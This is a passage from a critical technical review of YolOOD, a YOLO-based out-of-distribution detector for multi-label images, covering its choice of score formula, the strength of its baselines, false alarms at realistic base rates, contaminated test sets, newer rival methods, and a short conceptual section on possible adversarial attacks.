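| VOC | TACO | 49.99 | 16.61 | 28.80 |
| COCO | TACO | 40.57 | 16.63 | 14.50 |

YolOOD lost to JointEnergy in all four pairings when only the centre cell was responsible, but won three of them at $p=0.7$. The team chose 0.7 because it gave the best OOD results, which makes the results at that setting look slightly better than they should, but a fraction of 0.3 already gave most of the improvement. Ordinary YOLO may give many familiar photos low scores because it treats everything but an object's centre as background.

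None of these experiments separates the effect of the network's design from the effect of the box information, because YolOOD learns where each object is, while YOLO-cls learns only which classes a photo contains. YolOOD-a is the fairer comparison for someone who has only image labels. Its average FPR95 is 14.9%, so it retains about 70% of YolOOD-o's improvement over JointEnergy. But YolOOD-a still gets object locations from Grounding DINO, which YOLO-cls does not.

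### How the team chose the OOD score

YolOOD takes the sum over heads and the maximum over classes. The team also tried five other combinations. The table ranks all six by average FPR95, and the last column shows the number of pairings in which each beat JointEnergy on YOLO-cls.

| Heads | Classes | Average FPR95 | Pairings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Maximum | 12.9 | 6 of 6 |
| Product | Sum | 15.6 | 5 of 6 |
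| Product | Maximum | 16.2 | 4 of 6 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 17.9 | 4 of 6 |
| Sum | Sum | 35.3 | 1 of 6 |
| Maximum | Sum | 44.8 | 0 of 6 |

Zolfi and colleagues support their choice of formula only with results on the two OOD sets used in the main comparison, and they don't mention a separate set for making that choice. In the preprint, they instead took the maximum over the heads and wrote that other combinations did not help. In each version, the chosen formula is the one that did best on that version's test images, so the team probably chose it after seeing those results.

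The team could have avoided this by choosing YolOOD's formula with the artificial OOD images they made to tune ODIN and Mahalanobis. They created those images by blending pairs of familiar photos or shuffling 16 patches of one photo. They did switch to a cleaner method for the responsible-cell fractions, which the final version selects by mAP.

YolOOD wins all six pairings only with the chosen formula. Its advantage on average depends less on that choice, because four of the six formulas, including the one from the preprint, have a lower average than JointEnergy's 19.8%.

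### How strong the rivals were

A new method can look good because the older ones were tested under poor conditions. The table therefore compares FPR95 for two of the older scores across three studies: the YolOOD paper, the original JointEnergy tests by Wang and colleagues, and a rerun by Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025) in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 are standard image-classification networks.

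| Study and network | OOD set | JointEnergy, VOC | JointEnergy, COCO | Mahalanobis, VOC | Mahalanobis, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | ImageNet-22K | 41.01 | 33.48 | 41.74 | 46.86 |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet-22K | 31.96 | 31.51 | 78.02 | 94.04 |
| Aguilar and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet-22K | 41.83 | 38.81 | 52.24 | 71.26 |
| Zolfi and colleagues, YOLO-cls | Objects365out | 27.90 | 14.80 | 73.34 | 87.69 |
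| Zolfi and colleagues, YOLO-cls | NUS-WIDEout | 20.19 | 8.29 | 77.23 | 88.74 |

Mahalanobis does far worse in the YolOOD tests than in the main DenseNet results from 2021. On COCO with Objects365out, its AUROC is 52%, barely better than guessing. Zolfi and colleagues suggest that this is because the backbone was originally trained to detect objects, which gives it different features. That may contribute, but Mahalanobis did just as badly in 2021 on a ResNet trained on ordinary image classification. Its results also varied a lot between two studies that both used ResNet-101. Mahalanobis seems to be unreliable on multi-label images in general, so beating it is only weak evidence that YolOOD works well.

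The comparison with JointEnergy is a much better test, and the YolOOD team ran JointEnergy under good conditions. Its error rates on YOLO-cls are lower than any that Wang and colleagues reported for the same training sets with ImageNet photos as the OOD images. This may be partly because the YolOOD team used images of 640 by 640 pixels instead of 256 by 256, and because YOLO-cls is a more accurate classifier than the 2021 networks. The new OOD sets may also be easier for JointEnergy, even though the team designed them to be more realistic. The team reports no results on the older sets, so we can't tell whether the new ones are easier.

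JointEnergy wasn't always the best of the simple scores. In the 2021 DenseNet tests on VOC, summing the sigmoid probabilities of all the classes gave a lower FPR95 (38.57%) than JointEnergy (41.01%). The YolOOD comparison doesn't include this summed score.

The shared backbone makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because both networks start from the same features. But those features may suit YolOOD better. The backbone was trained on COCO's boxes, with heads that detect objects across a grid. YolOOD keeps this kind of head, while YOLO-cls has to learn to classify the photo as a whole. Repeating the comparison with a backbone trained only on image labels would have tested whether this gave YolOOD an advantage.

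JointEnergy dates from 2021 and the final YolOOD results from 2024, and better results than either are possible now. For example, *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) already reported lower error rates than JointEnergy's on VOC with the older OOD sets.

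## What the benchmarks leave untested: real deployment, newer methods and deliberate attack

### False alarms when unfamiliar images are rare

Slightly more than half of the photos in the test that paired VOC with Objects365out were unfamiliar. Most cameras would capture a far smaller share. The threshold used for FPR95 flags 5% of familiar images however good the method is, so if unfamiliar images are rare enough, most of the flagged images will be familiar ones.

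Suppose a user runs YolOOD-o on 10,000 images, of which 1% are unfamiliar. With the FPR95 of 16.38% from that pairing, it catches about 84 of the 100 unfamiliar images. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495 images, so only about one in seven flagged images is unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar share of 10,000 images | Unfamiliar images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
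| 50% | 4,181 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 836 | 450 | 65% |
| 1% | 84 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, JointEnergy would catch 72 of them and raise 495 false alarms. YolOOD would catch 12 more but raise just as many false alarms, so it wouldn't save the person checking them any work. A lower threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images would cut the false alarms to 99. Zolfi and colleagues don't report how many unfamiliar images YolOOD still catches at that setting. Many users would need that figure more than FPR95.

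The 5% is also an average, and some kinds of familiar image may set off false alarms much more often than others. In *EDGE*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that JointEnergy's FPR95 got worse when they removed images containing common classes from the test. A network tends to produce weaker outputs for classes with few training examples, so a photo that shows only a rare class can look unfamiliar.

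Object size can have a similar effect. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical detector that measures how far each object lies from the known classes. Familiar objects average a distance of 10 if small and 0 if large, unfamiliar objects lie 2 units farther out in both groups, and the standard deviation is 1. A single threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar objects flags about 10% of the small ones and almost none of the large ones. It catches about 76% of the small unfamiliar objects and misses all the large ones. Separate thresholds for the two sizes would catch about 64% of each.

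YolOOD may have this problem too, because a distant dog that only the fine grid detects cannot score above 1. The paper doesn't break down false alarms by object size or class. Separate thresholds for different object sizes might help. YolOOD no longer outputs box sizes, but the grid with the strongest response could serve as a rough substitute.

### Unknown objects beside known ones

Under the paper's definition, a photo with at least one known object is in-distribution, whatever else it shows. That is reasonable for sorting a photo collection, but it could make the alarm useless for a camera on a busy street. If the model knows cars and every frame contains a car, the correct output is never to raise an alarm, even with an unknown animal in the road.

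YolOOD has no other output that could indicate the animal. It is trained to give an objectness score of 0 to both unknown objects and bare tarmac, so a low score in one part of a photo doesn't show whether anything is there.

Researchers who need this information score each object separately. Lee and colleagues' method, PLUM, starts from an ordinary detector's boxes. It averages the backbone's features inside each box and measures their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class. It then ranks that distance only against those of familiar boxes of similar size, keeping boxes that touch the edge of the image separate from those that don't. In one example, the detector labels a giraffe "horse" with 96% confidence, but PLUM scores the giraffe 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

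With VOC as the training set, PLUM's AUROC is 91.5% on one OOD set and 94.5% on another. These figures are for individual boxes, so they aren't comparable with YolOOD's, which are for whole images. The Mahalanobis score did very badly in the YolOOD tests, but there it was computed from one set of features for the whole photo. Scoring one box at a time avoids mixing a dog's features with those of the bus beside it.

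Lee and colleagues also found that the last stage of the backbone separates unknown objects best, and that later layers, which serve only the known classes, do worse. YolOOD takes its score from the end of the network, so it might gain from a second check on the backbone's features in the cells with the highest objectness, though nobody has shown this.

PLUM can judge only objects that have a box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) show that on the standard benchmark for OOD object detection, one detector trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the images in one OOD set. AUROC and FPR95 ignore those images, so a method can score well while the detector misses most of the unknown objects.

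Their benchmark adds measures that count the objects themselves. One is unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the system finds and marks as unknown. Another is the share that the detector mistakes for a known class. Objects that resemble the known classes, such as foxes for a model that knows dogs, were easier to locate than less similar objects, but also easier to mistake for known ones. Zolfi and colleagues report one figure for each OOD set, which doesn't separate images that resemble the known classes from those that don't.

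FindMeIfYouCan doesn't test mixed scenes either, because its OOD images exclude every known class. A test for the street camera would need photos that contain both known and unknown objects, with each object labeled.

### Known objects in the OOD test sets

An OOD test set can contain familiar objects by mistake. If a NUS-WIDEout photo tagged "beach" also shows a person, a VOC model is right to accept it, but this counts as an error. Zolfi and colleagues removed the classes that overlap with the training sets, but a tag such as "beach" or "cityscape" doesn't rule out people or cars. They don't mention inspecting individual photos in the main text.

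Researchers have found many such mistakes in the standard object-detection benchmark. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that up to 13% of the objects in the benchmark's OOD sets belong to known classes. Montoya and colleagues, who removed labelled overlaps automatically and then inspected the remaining images by hand, found people, parts of people and dining tables. In some of the dining-table photos, the labels listed only the cutlery, glasses and food. Neither team examined the sets used for YolOOD, but Objects365out includes food such as tomatoes, so it could also contain unlabelled dining tables.

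YolOOD's results give a rough upper limit on how many NUS-WIDEout photos contain a known object. The COCO model accepts only 4.40% of the dataset's 13,149 photos as familiar, or about 579. If it accepts 95% of photos that contain a known object, as it does on COCO's test images, at most about 5% of NUS-WIDEout can contain one. The true share could be higher if the known objects are small or half-hidden.

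COCO's 80 classes include all 20 of VOC's, and both models were tested on the same NUS-WIDEout photos. The VOC model accepted about 18.5% of them, or roughly 2,430, while the COCO model accepted 579. If hidden people and cars explained most of the VOC model's acceptances, the COCO model should have accepted many more photos, so most of those acceptances are probably genuine errors.

Contamination would also make YolOOD look worse than it is. If 5% of the photos in an OOD set contain known objects and a detector correctly accepts 95% of them, those photos alone add 4.75 percentage points to its FPR95. JointEnergy's FPR95 would rise by about the same amount, so contamination is unlikely to have produced YolOOD's lead.

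A method could also score well by picking up differences in photographic style, because the familiar and unfamiliar photos come from different collections in most of the pairings. Lee and colleagues propose checking for this by scoring patches of background from both collections and seeing whether the scores differ. If the method responds only to objects, the AUROC for background patches should be 50%. They also cite an analysis in which VOS, an earlier object-level method, lost most of its advantage when both groups of objects came from COCO.

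The pairing of Objects365in with Objects365out comes closest to such a control for YolOOD, since both sets come from one collection. On that pairing, YolOOD-o still has a clearly lower FPR95 than JointEnergy but almost the same AUROC, so its lead at the usual threshold is not just an effect of comparing different collections. The background check would still be worth running on the other pairings.

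### Training on look-alikes

YolOOD learns what to ignore from the background of its training photos, which contain few objects that closely resemble the known classes. Wu and colleagues added such objects. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to suggest categories that resemble the known ones without belonging to them, and checked the suggestions by hand. They then gathered about 2,000 images in these categories from Caltech 256, a collection of object photos, and used another detector to remove any that contained a known object.

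They then trained existing detectors for 20 more passes over the original data and the new images, treating everything in the new images as background. For testing, they built two OOD sets of about 1,000 images each from a different source, and counted any detection in either set as an error. The near set contains objects similar to the known classes, and the far set contains less similar objects and plain backgrounds.

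The table shows how many errors a YOLO detector trained on driving scenes made. The filter is a separate OOD detector that compares each detected object with its nearest neighbours among the training examples.

| Detector | Near set | Far set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 701 | 666 |
| Original with filter | 363 | 371 |
| Further training | 133 | 85 |
| Further training with filter | 80 | 47 |

Further training alone removed 84% of the errors, the filter alone removed 46%, and the two together removed 91%. The team picked both the new training images and the near set for their resemblance to known classes, so some categories may appear in both. That overlap can't explain the whole improvement, because errors on the far set fell even more sharply. In an earlier version of the study, Wu and colleagues cut errors by up to 80% and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on known objects.

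This result supports YolOOD's central idea, that a network can learn to reject unfamiliar objects by treating them as background. It also suggests adding look-alike images to YolOOD's training, with the correct objectness set to 0 everywhere. YolOOD would then lose an advantage, that it doesn't need a separate set of OOD images. But 2,000 images is not many, and a user who has trained the network only on dogs and expects it to encounter foxes might find the extra data worthwhile.

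The experiment is also relevant to newer YOLO versions, which lack an objectness score. In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues used YOLOv10 and applied the penalty through the classification loss. Lowering the class scores on unfamiliar objects was enough to remove most of the errors.

### Newer multi-label methods

Three later methods for multi-label images take quite different routes. EDGE trains on a separate set of outliers, which are images with no known object. Its main addition is a loss that pushes their JointEnergy scores below those of the hardest familiar images:

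$$L_{\text{gap}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max\big(0,\;E(x')-\bar{E}_k+m\big)\big]$$

Here $E(x')$ is the JointEnergy score of an outlier $x'$, $\bar{E}_k$ is the average score of the $k$ lowest-scoring familiar images, and $m$ is the required gap between them. If $m = 1$ and $\bar{E}_k = 3.0$, an outlier that scores 2.5 gives a loss of 0.5, and one that scores 2.0 or less gives a loss of 0. Because the loss concentrates on the lowest-scoring familiar images, it helps the rare classes that JointEnergy tends to flag.

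Simply adding outliers to training can make detection worse. With COCO for training and Textures as the OOD set, an older way of training on outliers raised JointEnergy's FPR95 from 7.20% to 60.30%, while EDGE lowered it to 3.09%. Sun and colleagues think the older technique fails because it was designed for single-label images, where only the largest output matters.

The evidential method of Aguilar and colleagues needs no outliers. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence $\alpha$ that the class is present and an amount $\beta$ that it is absent. The probability of the class is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This is 50% whether both values are 2 or both are 20, but in the second case the network has ten times as much evidence. The OOD score combines both kinds of evidence over all classes. The method does better than JointEnergy on all three training sets, but only by 0.1 to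 1.6 points of FPR95.

Liu, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *CMOOD*, avoid training altogether. They use CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They compare each image with the names of the known classes ($\mathcal{B}$), with phrases related to those classes ($\mathcal{P}$) and with unrelated words ($\mathcal{N}$). If $\mu_k$ is the average similarity to the $k$ best matches in a list, the score is

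$$S(x)=2\mu_k(\mathcal{B},x)-\mu_k(\mathcal{P},x)-\mu_k(\mathcal{N},x)$$

The method subtracts the similarity to related phrases because an okapi can match a general description of a giraffe, such as "four-legged animal", almost as well as a giraffe does. The okapi should match the word "giraffe" less well, which lowers its score.

The table shows FPR95 with COCO as the source of the familiar images, next to the JointEnergy result that each team gives for comparison.

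| Method | OOD set | JointEnergy | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE, Sun and colleagues | Textures | 7.20 | 3.09 |
| Evidential, Aguilar and colleagues | ImageNet-22K | 38.81 | 37.20 |
| CMOOD, Liu and colleagues | ImageNet-22K | 41.81 | 20.37 |
| CMOOD, Liu and colleagues | Textures | 17.72 | 21.63 |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods against one another or against YolOOD. JointEnergy's FPR95 on Textures is 7.20% in one study and 17.72% in another, although both take their familiar images from the same source. The studies use different networks and training, and that alone can matter more than the choice of score. All three teams also test on OOD images with a single label, which Zolfi and colleagues considered too simple a test.

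CMOOD's results also vary a lot with the OOD set. It does worse than JointEnergy in the last row of the table, and with VOC's classes it wrongly accepts 59.6% of the images in a set called SSB-hard. Using CLIP also changes the problem, since CLIP may have been trained on many pictures of okapis. That helps in practice, but it means CMOOD's results don't show how a network handles kinds of object that were missing from its training data.

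None of the three teams ran YolOOD in its main comparisons. Liu and colleagues mention it as earlier work, and the other two papers don't cite it. In April 2026, Ben-Gurion University's page for the paper by Zolfi and colleagues listed four citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. That is a small number for a CVPR paper almost two years old, and it suggests that few other groups have built on the method, though this doesn't count against it. The most useful comparison would run YolOOD and EDGE with the same backbone and OOD sets, because YolOOD learns what to reject from ordinary backgrounds, whereas EDGE uses a separate collection.

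### Deliberate attack

None of these tests has so far included a deliberate attempt to defeat the detector. Aguilar and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks from natural problems such as corrupted images and unseen data, and study only unseen data. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction and match each problem with its own defence. Training on look-alikes helps a detector reject unfamiliar objects, while adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, helps it resist small malicious changes.

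The YolOOD paper contains no attack experiment and doesn't claim that the method resists attacks. Its error rates don't measure such resistance, because FPR95 is an average over photos that nobody chose to fool YolOOD, whereas an attacker looks for the exceptions. YolOOD-o accepted about 1,911 unfamiliar photos in the VOC test with Objects365out, and an attacker who can try many objects needs to find only one that it accepts. As Wu and colleagues point out, this kind of attack requires no altered pixels and no access to the training data.

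An attacker could also place a known object beside an unknown one. As with the street camera, even a perfect version of YolOOD would accept the scene, so better training can't solve this.

An attacker could also fool a detector with small changes to the pixels, exploiting the same sensitivity that ODIN's pixel shift relies on. YolOOD may be easier to trick into accepting an unfamiliar image than into rejecting a familiar one. To get an unfamiliar image accepted, an attacker needs to raise one class's score in at most three of the 8,400 cells, one on each grid, whereas making a familiar dog look unfamiliar requires lowering the scores in every cell that responds to the dog, which could be hundreds.

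This count is only a rough guide, because neighbouring cells share features and a single change can affect many of them. The cap of 1 on each grid's contribution also offers a little protection, because an attacker must raise the contribution of more than one grid if the threshold is above 1. JointEnergy has no such cap, so one very large output can push an image's score above any threshold.

Three of YolOOD's authors, Amit, Shabtai and Elovici, had already worked on OOD detection in *FOOD: Fast Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2021), written with Moshe Levy and Ishai Rosenberg. Zolfi and colleagues cite it among the methods for single-label images. The Fujitsu centre planned to use OOD detection differently, to catch new kinds of threat by treating an attack as another unfamiliar input. Such a detector might work well against attackers who don't know about it but fail against one who designs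 an input to evade it.

The team could measure the difference by letting an attacker who knows the score formula change each pixel of the OOD photos up to a set limit, then recomputing FPR95 as that limit rises. Running JointEnergy on YOLO-cls under the same limits would show whether the objectness score makes the attack harder or easier.
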